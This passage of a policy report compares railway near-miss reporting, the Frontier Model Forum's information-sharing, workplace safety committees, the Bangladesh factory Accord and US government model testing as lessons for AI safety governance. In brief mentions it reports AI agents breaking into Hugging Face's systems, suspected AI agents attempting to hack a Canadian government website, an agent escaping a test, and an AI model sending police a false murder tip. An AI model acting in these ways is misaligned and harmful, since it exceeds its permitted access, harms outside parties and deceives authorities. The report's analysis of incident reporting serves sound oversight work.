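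The railways' worry is reasonable in principle, because protection is most valuable to people who expect to be caught. But denying protection when a manager has already seen the violation prevents some of the easiest abuse. To get the trials started, the unions also accepted a limit of two protected reports for certain kinds of event. Four of the six large railways still had not joined by August 2025, so concern about repeat reporters was probably not their only reason for staying out.

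Some railways said their own systems were better. Union Pacific told Kelley that waiting for information to return from a federal system made it harder to respond quickly, and Canadian Pacific's successor also wanted more timely information. Both had taken part in early trials and left. Union Pacific left even though SMART-TD had reported, four years into the five-year trial, that participants gave the system high marks. An opinion article, Trains' *Class I railroads must join confidential close call reporting system*, attributes both departures to the loss of power to discipline workers.

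Speed is a reasonable concern, because NASA has to check each report and remove the names. But a company that runs its own hotline also keeps the reports and decides how much to trust the people who make them. A large railway can therefore comfortably rely on its own hotline instead of joining. After the East Palestine derailment, public anger made it hard for railways to refuse, and they could easily promise to join. By 2025, rail safety legislation had stalled in Congress, and the railways had less reason to keep their promise.

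### What the railway evaluations found

Kelley reports an FRA analysis in which accidents per million train miles fell by about 20 per cent at participating railways and by 3 per cent at others over the same period. Some early trials cut derailments by as much as 40 per cent. But railways choose whether to join, as chemical companies did with Responsible Care. Those whose managers and unions already cooperate are probably more likely to join, and that cooperation may make them safer whether or not they do.

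The same difficulty affects the best-known example of what can happen without the system. In April 2016, an Amtrak train hit a backhoe near Chester, Pennsylvania, killing two workers and injuring 39 other people. At the time, Amtrak's unions had temporarily withdrawn from the system during contract negotiations and a dispute over a strict new discipline policy. Federal investigators found more than two dozen unsafe conditions and concluded that an effective reporting programme would have alerted managers to them. That seems likely, but the hostility that led the unions to withdraw was also a safety problem, so formally restoring the programme might not have been enough.

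The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (July 2026) described a trial at three terminals of a large freight railway. It does not name the company, but the details match Norfolk Southern's trial. Managers from the safety department took an active part, and the peer review teams generally worked well together. But many workers doubted that the company would keep reports confidential or spare the people who made them from punishment. The number and quality of reports varied between sites.

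The company had planned only a 12-month trial. Workers had seen earlier safety schemes disappear after a year, so they had little reason to expect this one to last. Staff held the initial briefings between jobs over two days, and anyone absent missed them. The evaluators interviewed people during the first nine months, and trust might have grown later. The company has since extended the trial to about 18 months, but the FRA's first demonstration lasted more than five years, partly because trust takes time to build.

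Confidentiality doesn't ensure that anyone learns from the reports either. One team corrected some outdated terminology at its own terminal. When the evaluators asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but nobody had suggested correcting it there.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) rule of April 2026, *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors*, makes joining somewhat easier. Railways normally have to revoke an engineer's or conductor's certificate after certain safety violations, and participating railways used to need an FRA waiver to avoid doing so. The rule forbids revocation when both NASA and the peer review team have accepted the event as a close call. Unions wanted every agreement to require a union signature. The FRA refused because some participating workers have no union and because the requirement might slow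 the system's growth. But it agreed that union involvement increases trust, and the evaluation suggests that a railway starting without it might struggle to persuade people to report.

### What AI developers share through the Frontier Model Forum

In AI, the most developed arrangement is for companies to report to one another. The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). In testimony to Congress in June 2026, the Forum's director listed six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026).

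The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards);
- threats, such as attempts to steal a model or tamper with it;
- dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ability of models to act on their own.

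Only members of the Frontier Model Forum take part in its information-sharing for now. They may use what they receive for listed safety purposes, such as testing models, detecting attacks and fixing their own weaknesses. The Forum says its legal arrangements protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, describes plans to try sharing with frontier developers outside the Forum and to build channels to governments.

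Developers outside the Forum may end up with a separate system for sharing warnings. Nvidia signed the White House Accord but does not belong to the Forum. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in August that the Open Secure AI Alliance was planning a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Unless the two systems exchange warnings, developers in one may miss warnings shared only in the other.

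The Forum reports that members have shared information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this has led to "concrete safety and security improvements". But its two updates in 2026 don't give the number of reports or an example of a flaw that a member fixed after a warning. Outsiders can't tell from these updates whether companies exchange important information every week or only occasionally.

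Two of the Forum's activities give a little more evidence of what interests members. *Frontier Model Forum*, a marketing page that cites Bloomberg, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models. The Forum has also published a draft scale for jailbreaks, which, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, scores each one from 0 to 3 on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works, and how easy it is to find and to use. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

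Rival AI developers have good reason to share information about model copying and jailbreaks, because outsiders are attacking all of them. Reporting is more uncomfortable for a pilot who has to admit her own mistake. The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer telling its rivals that its kill switch had failed or that an agent had escaped from a test. The Forum's categories might cover some of these cases, but the Forum hasn't said publicly whether any member has reported one.

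The public often learns about AI failures late. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which the company disclosed on 9 October. It also reports that suspected AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website in May and June, and that Transluce, an outside research group, told the government about the attempts in late September. Developers may have warned one another sooner in private, but there is no public evidence that they did.

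The Forum's agreement is between companies, so it doesn't protect employees as ASAP protects pilots. An engineer who notices that colleagues skipped a test still depends on the employer's own policy or whistleblower law. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of staff who had talked to outside evaluators could make others more cautious.

### Whether reporting near misses should be compulsory

The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports, because companies would share less if telling another member about a problem automatically created a duty to tell a regulator. It also thinks compulsory reports should cover only clearly defined, serious incidents, leaving near misses mainly to voluntary channels. Otherwise officials might receive so many minor reports that they overlook the important ones.

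*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, recommends making reports of near misses compulsory too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for compulsory reporting. OpenAI notified European authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation or regular sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI also recommends that governments investigate serious near misses independently and test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.

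The experience of airlines and railways supports the Forum's claim that people report less when they fear punishment. But the Forum's members would also benefit from fewer legal duties, and the Hugging Face case suggests that a narrow definition can leave out very serious events. GovAI's plan has a different weakness, which is that a regulator can require reports of near misses but often can't detect a company that fails to report one. Companies that expect punishment may then keep quiet, just as the pilot would, so a compulsory system would probably need a safe harbour that companies trust.

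### What the public gets to see

Protecting reports also keeps information from people who may have good reason to want it. After the Lexington crash, Comair's pilot reports might have shown whether the airline had known about similar mistakes. Supporters of confidentiality reply that the reports would not exist without it. The Flight Safety Foundation and others estimated that about 98 per cent of voluntarily disclosed information would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. The Foundation was campaigning for legal protection, and such a precise figure is hard to test, but it seems very likely that participants would report less.

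That reply works only for information that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If a company already has to disclose an incident, keeping the incident confidential because the company also reported it to a safety body would leave the public worse off. A good system therefore has to separate events that deserve protection from those that should be made public anyway. It also has to separate the original reports from what the body publishes about them.

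| | Airline programme | Railway system | Frontier Model Forum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Airline employees | Railway employees | Member companies |
| Who reviews the information | Airline, union and FAA | NASA, then a team from the railway, unions and FRA without the names | Other members |
| Protection | No FAA penalty or company discipline for accepted reports | No discipline, FRA penalty or loss of certificate for accepted reports | Confidentiality and limits on use |
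| What the public gets | No general right to the reports | A searchable database without names | General updates and guidance |
| Source | AeroSafety World | SMART-TD; Kelley | Frontier Model Forum |

The railway system comes closest to satisfying both sides. Because of its exclusions, a company can't use it to hide a crash that injured someone, but the public can still read about many smaller mistakes in the database. An AI version could protect a developer that reported an agent that tried to escape from a test but didn't reach anyone else's computers. If the agent broke into another company's computers, the developer would have to disclose the break-in publicly.

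Reports would be harder to anonymize in AI. NASA treats a detail as identifying if it clearly narrows the possible sources of a report to fewer than three people. There are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of locomotive engineers, so a description of an unusual model or test could easily identify one of them. An AI body might have to publish only yearly totals and general lessons, or withhold the details until the company had fixed the problem.

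A reporting system for AI developers would need a trusted place to keep the original reports. Railway workers can report safely to NASA partly because it can't discipline them. The European Commission can fine AI developers, so they might hesitate to admit mistakes to it. The public, however, might distrust a body that the developers control. A small independent office with no power to punish could hold the reports and publish its own findings, if the law protected its files from courts and other agencies.

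In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries start a pilot programme for sharing information about serious AI failures and near misses, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. He cited aviation as the example. The railway trial suggests that these countries should plan for the pilot to last well over a year, because people may wait to see what happens to those who report first.

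## The workers' seat: voluntary and compulsory safety committees

A joint health and safety committee, on which managers and workers from one workplace meet regularly, can give workers the right to look for hazards and oblige their employer to respond when they find one. A reporting programme does neither, though it protects workers who have already noticed a problem. Many non-union employers have never set up a committee by choice, so some governments have made committees compulsory. Ontario's experience is especially useful because the province encouraged voluntary committees for two years before requiring them.

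### How a committee works

By the early 1990s, nine of Canada's thirteen jurisdictions required joint committees, usually in workplaces with at least 20 employees (Bernard, *Canada*, 1995). Workers and management normally have the same number of seats and share the chair. Where there is a union, it decides how to choose the worker members. Elsewhere the workers choose them, but most laws don't say how. In a survey of Ontario workplaces that an advisory council published in 1986, managers had appointed the worker members or picked them from volunteers in about 35 per cent of committees, and workers had elected them in only 32 per cent. Worker members chosen by managers have less reason to raise complaints that managers would find awkward.

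Suppose a worker member of an Ontario factory's safety committee suspects that fumes from a new solvent are making people ill. The law lets her inspect the workplace during paid hours, and the employer has to make the solvent's safety data sheet available. If someone faints, she can help investigate, and she can accompany the government inspector. Her employer may not punish her for any of this. If she persuades the committee to recommend better ventilation, management has 21 days to reply in writing, under a rule Ontario added in 1990.

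Management can still say no. In most of Canada the committee only advises, so she would have to convince an inspector that the employer was breaking the law. Any worker who thought the fumes were dangerous could also refuse to work near them. Quebec gives its committees more power. If the two sides can't agree, either can appeal to a provincial agency, whose decision binds both. Quebec's committees also choose the protective equipment that suits their workplace, and the employer has to buy it.

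An early draft of Ontario's 1990 law would have let a trained worker member stop dangerous work alone. Businesses objected, and the final version normally requires trained worker and management members to agree. If they disagree, work continues and they call an inspector. Freeman and Lazear's model would predict this objection.

### What compulsion changed in Ontario

Ontario passed a law encouraging committees in 1976 and made them compulsory under an act of 1978. The 1986 survey asked workplaces when they had set theirs up. Bernard gives these shares of workplaces with at least 20 workers:

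| Year | All workplaces | With a union | Without a union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | 30% | 39% | 17% |
| 1978 | 37% | 48% | 22% |
| 1980 | 65% | 75% | 52% |
| 1984 | 93% | 96% | 88% |

Before safety committees became mandatory, they were more than twice as common where workers had a union to press for one. The mandate nearly closed that gap, although Canadian governments hardly ever fined anyone for breaking the rules. The figures rely on people's memories and leave out workplaces that had closed before the survey, but neither problem could easily explain such a large rise in committees.

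The mandate did much less to make committees work as the law intended. Only about 22 per cent of workplaces with a committee fully complied with the act. In workplaces without a union, 38 per cent of committees never reported to a meeting of workers, compared with about 18 per cent in unionized workplaces. Members thought management had more influence than workers on between a quarter and a third of committees, and that workers had more influence on only about a tenth.

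Managers minded the committees less than many had feared. About 89 per cent of those who served on one described relations as cooperative, and 56 per cent rated its safety record as better than adequate. Some employers had probably overestimated the trouble a committee would cause and refused one that would have left them no worse off. They might have learned this from a trial period, without a law. But managers may have liked the committees partly because they could ignore them.

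Employers were less comfortable with a strong body above the workplace. In 1991 Ontario opened the Workplace Health and Safety Agency, run jointly by employers and unions, to train committee members. The unions wanted three weeks of training and the employers thought one was enough. When a majority voted for a compromise that varied by industry, five of the nine employer members resigned. The agency found replacements and began its programme in 1993, but the province later disbanded it. According to ISHN's *Reinvention in Ontario*, union leaders called the decision "ruthless" and noted that injuries had fallen by 18 per cent since 1990. Ontario had also been through a recession, which usually reduces injuries, so the agency probably wasn't the only cause of the fall.

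### Whether committees reduce injuries

The best evidence on compulsion comes from *The Effectiveness of Bill 70 and Joint Health and Safety Committees* (Lewchuk, Robb and Walters, 1996), which uses workers' compensation records from individual Ontario firms between 1976 and 1989 to study accidents that kept someone off work. Where managers and workers were somewhat sympathetic to running safety together, the mandatory committees significantly reduced these accidents. Where either side resisted, the mandate seems to have made little difference. A law can make a reluctant party attend without making it cooperate. The law may still have been useful, because some of the firms that did well might never have started a committee without it.

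Britain relied on encouragement for much longer. The government began urging firms to set up safety committees in 1927. In 1961 the chief inspector of factories complained that "too many firms still have no safety organisation whatever", as Sirrs recounts in *Accidents and Apathy* (2015). From the late 1970s, a union could insist on a committee if the employer recognised it, but workers without a union had no such right.

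That left Britain with many different arrangements to compare. Reilly, Paci and Holl used a 1990 national survey to estimate injury rates in 432 private manufacturing workplaces, allowing for differences such as size, industry and region (*Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, 1995). Nichols, Walters and Tasiran later tried to repeat the analysis with the same survey (*The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, 2004).

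| Who deals with safety | Injuries per 1,000 employees, Reilly and colleagues | Injuries per 1,000 employees, Nichols and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Safety committee, unions choose all worker members | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Safety committee, unions choose some | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Safety committee, unions choose none | 5.7 | 4.1 |

In the original estimates, workplaces where unions chose all the committee's worker members had less than half the injuries of those where management decided alone. British officials quoted this result in several policy documents, and Britain's union federation, the TUC, used it in *The Union Effect*. They paid less attention to the finding that committees without any union-chosen members did almost as well. Reilly and colleagues took that finding as a reason to require committees in workplaces without unions too.

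The differences almost vanished when Nichols and colleagues repeated the analysis, and none in the table was statistically significant. They think the original analysis had too many variables (about 40) for so few workplaces, so small changes in how the workplaces were sorted could change the result. After combining every kind of joint arrangement into one group, they estimated 2.9 injuries per 1,000 employees, against 3.4 under management alone, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In a similar comparison using a 1998 survey, the gap was only 0.7 on a base of 16.3. They concluded only that employers shouldn't leave safety to management alone, and even that is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports.

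Oregon made safety committees compulsory in 1991. Weil (1999), in *Are mandated health and safety committees substitutes for or supplements to labor unions?*, compared government inspection records from the two years before and the two years after. Enforcement of safety law became considerably stronger in workplaces with a union but only slightly stronger elsewhere. The study did not measure injuries, but enforcement matters a great deal to a worker whose manager has rejected her recommendation. A committee seat seems to have helped her obtain it mainly when her workplace also had a union.

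Pennsylvania does not require joint safety committees, but since 1994 it has given firms with a certified one a 5 per cent discount on their workers' compensation insurance. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2010) evaluated the scheme with records from 1996 to 2006. Firms that trained their committee members, as the scheme required, had fewer injuries afterwards. But so many others skipped the training or broke other rules that Liu and colleagues could detect no overall benefit. As with Responsible Care in the chemical industry, firms could get the reward for joining without doing much of the required work.

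### How far selection explains the results

Safer employers may be more willing to have a committee, a problem that also complicated the railway evaluations. *Organizational practices and workplace health and safety*, a survey of 312 manufacturers in Ontario, found lower injury rates where workers had more say in decisions. Managers at the safer firms also thought safety more important, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the effect of their attitudes from the effect of workers' say.

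Selection can also hide a real benefit. *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain* (Litwin, 2000) found that unions "gravitate to accident-prone workplaces", and committees often come with unions. A good committee may also encourage people to report injuries they would once have kept quiet about. When Nichols and colleagues tried to correct the 1998 figures for causes running in both directions, they estimated 26 injuries per 1,000 employees with joint arrangements and 36 without. The size of these estimates is hard to trust, because both are far above the 16 per 1,000 that the survey recorded for manufacturing as a whole. But if the correction is even roughly right, the simpler comparison understated how much committees reduce injuries.

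Sojourner and Yang ran a cleaner test, comparing American workplaces where a union barely won its election with workplaces where it barely lost. The two groups are probably much alike apart from the union. According to *Health and Safety Reps in COVID-19*, the study found more enforcement of safety law where the union had won, and workers there made more of the complaints that lead to inspections. This supports Weil's result, although it concerns unions rather than committees.

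Ontario's mandate removes part of the selection problem, because nearly every sizeable firm had to have a committee whatever its record. But cooperation was not randomly assigned, and managers who got on well with their workers might have reduced accidents during the 1980s anyway. Selection could therefore explain much of the original British result and some of the gap between Ontario's cooperative and resistant firms. Selection is a weaker explanation for Oregon because Weil followed changes over time there, so lasting differences between union and non-union workplaces matter less.

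Workers' representatives also may not be able to prevent the worst accidents. In Spain, workplaces with elected safety delegates had fewer minor accidents but no fewer serious or fatal ones, according to *The Role of the Unitary Prevention Delegates in the Participative Management*. The study may have missed a small effect, but the result is discouraging for AI, where people want a safety body mainly to prevent rare and very serious accidents.

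### Offering employers fewer inspections

California gave employers a reason to want a joint committee. Starting in 1979, committees of managers and union members at a few large construction sites did inspections and investigated complaints under the state's Cooperative Self-Inspection Program, which Joseph Rees studied in *Reforming the Workplace* (1988). In return, the state safety agency stopped its routine visits to those sites, which let it send inspectors to more dangerous ones.

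The unions had to agree before a site could take part, which gave them some power to insist on a committee that worked. This mattered because the company gained most from the inspectors' absence, while the workers would suffer if the committee did a poor job. The sites had good accident records, but companies with experienced safety staff and strong unions were likely to do well under any system.

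The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a similar idea in 1982 with its Voluntary Protection Programs. To reach the top level, a workplace needs a good safety system, worker involvement and an injury rate below its industry's average. OSHA then takes the workplace off its list for routine inspections but still investigates complaints, deaths and serious accidents. If the workers have a union, it must support the application and can later end the workplace's membership by withdrawing that support, but workers without a union have no equivalent veto.

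The programme had 581 members in 2000, only 12 of them construction sites, according to Oregon OSHA's *Oregon Health and Safety Resource* (2000). By October 2012 it had about 2,370, still a tiny share of America's workplaces. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that OSHA evaluate its voluntary programmes before expanding them. In 2009 it reported that OSHA's checks didn't ensure that only qualified workplaces took part, and that some members had injury rates above their industry's average. After workers died at member sites, the files often didn't show whether programme staff had reconsidered the site's membership.

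Workplaces need a low injury rate to join, so their low rates afterwards are weak evidence that membership helped. The growth in membership is clearer evidence that employers value relief from inspection. American officials can't yet offer frontier developers the same relief, because no federal agency routinely inspects them. The European Commission comes closer by promising signatories of its Code fewer requests for information.

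### Why American law limits committees that employers create

An American employer that wants to hear from its workers can't always set up a committee and choose its members. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids employers to dominate a "labor organization", a term that covers any committee in which employees take part and deal with the employer over grievances, pay, hours or working conditions. Critics often described the representation plans of the 1920s as company-controlled substitutes for unions, and Congress wanted to stop companies from creating such substitutes.

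This rule was applied to Electromation, a company without a union, after it created five "action committees" to deal with complaints about matters such as bonuses, attendance and leave. Employees sat on them with managers and were supposed to collect their colleagues' ideas. The Teamsters union, which was trying to organise the plant, objected. In December 1992 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled that the committees were labour organisations and that the company had unlawfully dominated them.

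The ruling left employers some freedom. One Board member, Dennis Devaney, wrote that the rule was not a general ban on communication between employers and employees. A committee that only carries out a management task falls outside the definition, and employees can form an independent council. But safety at work is a working condition, and in 1993 the Board ruled against several safety committees that DuPont had controlled at a plant in New Jersey. Congress passed a bill in 1996 to give employers more freedom, but President Clinton vetoed it.

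A frontier developer could probably ask a group of staff whether a model was ready for release without breaking this rule, because the safety of a product isn't obviously a working condition. The risk would grow if the group also discussed discipline for speaking out, confidentiality agreements or workload, all of which affect whether people feel able to raise concerns. The safest course would be to let employees elect their own representatives and control their own meetings. Ontario's experience with hand-picked members suggests that this would also make the committee more useful.

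### What AI developers' employees have asked for

AI developers' employees have so far campaigned mainly for the freedom to speak. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) describes an open letter that current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in June 2024. The staff wrote that the companies knew a great deal about the dangers of their models, had only weak duties to tell governments and had "strong financial incentives" to avoid effective oversight. They thought ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because these protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks weren't yet illegal.

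The signatories wanted the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Where no such route existed, they wanted to be able to go public without punishment. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders, but neither gives ordinary employees a vote.

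California has since met some of these demands. A state law in force since January 2026 bars frontier developers from punishing staff who manage catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer whose job doesn't involve those risks may have less protection. Employees continued to give warnings that year, including a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September.

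In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, Ferreras (2025) argues that protecting whistleblowers misses the main problem. Regulators will always know less than the companies, and a generous departure package with a confidentiality clause can outweigh a legal right to speak. She would give an AI company's employees their own chamber alongside the shareholders' board. The two chambers would choose the top managers together, and each could veto major strategic decisions.

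This would go well beyond German practice, where workers elect half of the supervisory board at large companies but the shareholders' side chooses the chair, who can break a tie. It would also go far beyond what an employer would accept voluntarily in Freeman and Lazear's model, so it would almost certainly need a law. Its main advantage is that employees would take part before the company made a decision, whereas a whistleblower usually acts afterwards.

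### How much power the employees have

AI researchers are in a stronger position than most factory workers because their skills are scarce and rival companies want to hire them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew it. AI researchers also have inside knowledge that outside evaluators need.

Employees who have power won't necessarily use it for safety. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and within days he did. They may have thought the board was wrong or feared that the company would collapse. Many also owned equity and expected to sell some of it in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If Ferreras's second chamber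 had existed at OpenAI then, it would presumably have sided with Altman.

Paying AI engineers in shares weakens the comparison with a factory committee. A machine operator who argues for a guard is protecting her own hands. Suppose an AI engineer owns shares worth $2 million, and delaying a model would cut their value by 5 per cent, or $100,000. If the delay also removed a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would halve the share price, it would save her only $10,000 on average. Her shares would give her a reason to vote against the delay, though she might still vote for it because she cares about other people.

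Speaking up is also risky for one person acting alone. OpenAI dismissed three employees in 2026 after a dispute over their contacts with outside evaluators. Until 2024, former staff who criticised the company could lose their shares under its exit agreements, and OpenAI dropped those terms only after they became public. People with rare skills can find another job more easily, but similar work may exist only at other developers, which may hesitate to hire someone known for disclosing secrets. If the most worried employees resign, those who remain will be less worried on average and may elect representatives who see little danger.

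No current AI safety body reserves a seat for workers. The White House Accord doesn't ask companies to let employees choose any members of their internal teams or board committees, but the Bangladesh Accord on factory safety gave unions as many seats as clothing brands. *Uneven Protection at Work During COVID-19* reports that workplace safety committees work best when their worker members have union support, time for training and a way to bring in an inspector, which suggests that an AI employee representative would need similar help as well as a seat. Unions are rare among AI researchers, so independent evaluators such as METR might have to provide some of that help.

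### Workers who use AI or compete with it

A developer's own staff can't represent everyone whose work AI changes. A nurse may know that a hospital's AI system overlooks certain symptoms, and a call centre worker may know how it feels to have software time every call. Neither can say whether a new model might help someone build a weapon. A researcher at the developer is much better able to judge this, but she may never see the hospital, and she profits when it buys the product.

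Existing safety committees could already deal with some of these problems. At Bell Canada, studies by joint committees showed that monitoring individual employees' performance caused harmful stress. Bernard reports that the worker members then persuaded the company to stop the monitoring, which their union had failed to achieve through ordinary bargaining. A committee could study AI monitoring in the same way. This approach works less well for job losses, because evidence about stress won't dissuade an employer that expects to save a lot of money by replacing people.

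Unions representing these workers have begun dealing directly with developers. In December 2023 Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, agreed to share information about AI and to let workers' views inform its development. The agreement did not give unions a say over when Microsoft releases a model. A frontier safety body could offer unions a seat, but it would then have to decide whether its work covered jobs and monitoring. Including those subjects might drive away developers willing to accept duties only on severe risks, much as xAI signed only the safety chapter of the European Code. Excluding them would give unions little reason to take part.

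Canadian unions have usually preferred two-sided committees to tripartite ones. Bernard explains that they see government as another large employer, so they expect employers to outnumber them two to one on a tripartite board. Governments also buy AI systems and want their own countries' developers to succeed. A union offered a third of the seats on an AI body would therefore have good reason to ask how often officials were likely to vote with the companies.

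## Keeping companies and governments in after they have joined

A company or government that gained by joining a safety body may later do better by leaving. Suppose audits and delayed releases cost a developer 30 a year, and membership brings it 40, of which 30 comes from reassuring a worried public. If the public loses interest, the benefit falls to 10 and the developer loses 20 a year by staying. A company also gets much of the good publicity on the day it signs, before most of the work.

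Competition can make membership no longer worthwhile. If a developer outside the body starts winning customers by releasing its models sooner, members lose more from each delay. A member that put the benefit of joining at 40 and the burden of its duties at 30 might then find that the burden had risen to 45. Anthropic made its promise to pause conditional for much the same reason.

Companies that joined to avoid a law may lose that reason to stay if an election brings in officials who don't intend to pass it. The new officials may also see the body as their opponents' project and stop giving it people or money.

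### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Western clothing companies responded by founding two bodies to inspect the Bangladeshi factories they bought from. In May, unions and a group of mostly European brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. In July, Walmart, Gap, Target and other mostly North American companies founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Each body was meant to last five years.

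| | Accord | Alliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | More than 200 | Fewer than 30 |
| Unions | Two global federations and several Bangladeshi unions signed; half the seats on the steering committee, under a neutral chair | None signed; some labour advisers |
| Enforcing companies' promises | Unions could take a company to binding arbitration | Unions had no right to bring a claim |
| Funding | Fees based on how much a company bought, up to $500,000 a year | Fees on the same principle, up to $1 million a year |
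| Repairs reported | About 85 per cent of the hazards first found, at about 1,600 factories (May 2018) | 93 per cent, at more than 600 factories (December 2018) |
| After five years | Most companies signed a successor agreement | Closed as planned |

The Alliance's repair rate looks better, but it had about five more months and far fewer factories. Each body also reported its own figures, and a factory's hazards could drop out of the count when the body cut it off for refusing to make repairs. The rates therefore don't show whether binding terms helped.

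The Accord and the Alliance had great power over factories because their members placed so many orders. A factory that refused to install fire doors could lose all of a body's members as customers at once, and each body cut off scores of factories. The Bangladeshi government ran a separate programme for exporters that supplied neither group. It could not make the same threat, and repairs under it went much more slowly. Those factories were often smaller and poorer, which explains part of the difference, but buyers' market power probably accounts for most of the repairs at Accord and Alliance factories.

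Arbitration put pressure on the brands instead. Accord companies had promised to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs. In 2016 the two global union federations brought cases against two brands, which they accused of failing to get suppliers to make repairs on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories. Nobody could have won that money from an Alliance member through arbitration. But these were two cases among more than 200 companies, so it is hard to know how many of the others kept their promises because they feared arbitration.

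The same clause kept some companies out. Gap feared lawsuits in American courts and said it would sign the Accord if the dispute procedure changed. Walmart also objected to the procedure. A few American companies signed anyway, including PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, so American law didn't make joining impossible. But two of the largest buyers in the world stayed out, partly because the Accord's promises were enforceable.

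When the first Accord expired in 2018, about 190 companies signed a three-year successor. Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government wanted the foreign inspectors to leave, and after a long court case a new local council took over the inspections in June 2020. Manufacturers, brands and unions have equal numbers of seats on the council, so the unions went from half the votes to a third. In 2021 the brands signed a separate international agreement that kept their promises to the unions binding, and they renewed it in 2023 and extended it to Pakistan. Many Alliance members backed a smaller monitoring group after 2018, but like the Alliance, it had no binding agreement with unions.

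The Accord may have lasted longer than the Alliance more because of its unions than because of arbitration. The unions were full parties to the agreement and had their own reasons to demand its renewal, while the Alliance had no equivalent party to ask its members to sign again. European brands in the Accord also faced campaigners who would have noticed if a brand had left.

Binding terms would be harder for an AI body to get than they were in the clothing industry, where brands agreed to inspections of their suppliers' factories and could make the suppliers bear much of the cost. Frontier developers would be agreeing to inspections of their own work, and no group of customers yet buys enough from all of them to insist on inspections.

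### The American government as a partner

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, examine their models before and after release. Haven (2024) pointed out in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that the full agreements weren't public and that the announcement didn't mention any consequences for a company that ignored the results. Companies had made a similar promise to Britain's institute in 2023. By June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept it, but outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had shared any model before release.

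The American agreements survived a change of president, although the institute changed a great deal. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the centre's main job stayed more or less the same and that it would continue to make voluntary agreements with companies.

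In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to match the administration's priorities. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could see what a model could do if someone bypassed its protections.

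Anthropic renegotiated its agreement during a bitter dispute with another part of the government, the Pentagon. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. The dispute also affected CAISI. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job. Other experts may now be more reluctant to leave a developer to work for the government.

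In June, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out Trump's new order on testing. They also told it to take down the announcement of the May agreements. OpenAI and other companies spoke up for CAISI. Their support fits the participation condition, because CAISI's likely replacement as a tester was a group of security officials who might delay a release with less explanation.

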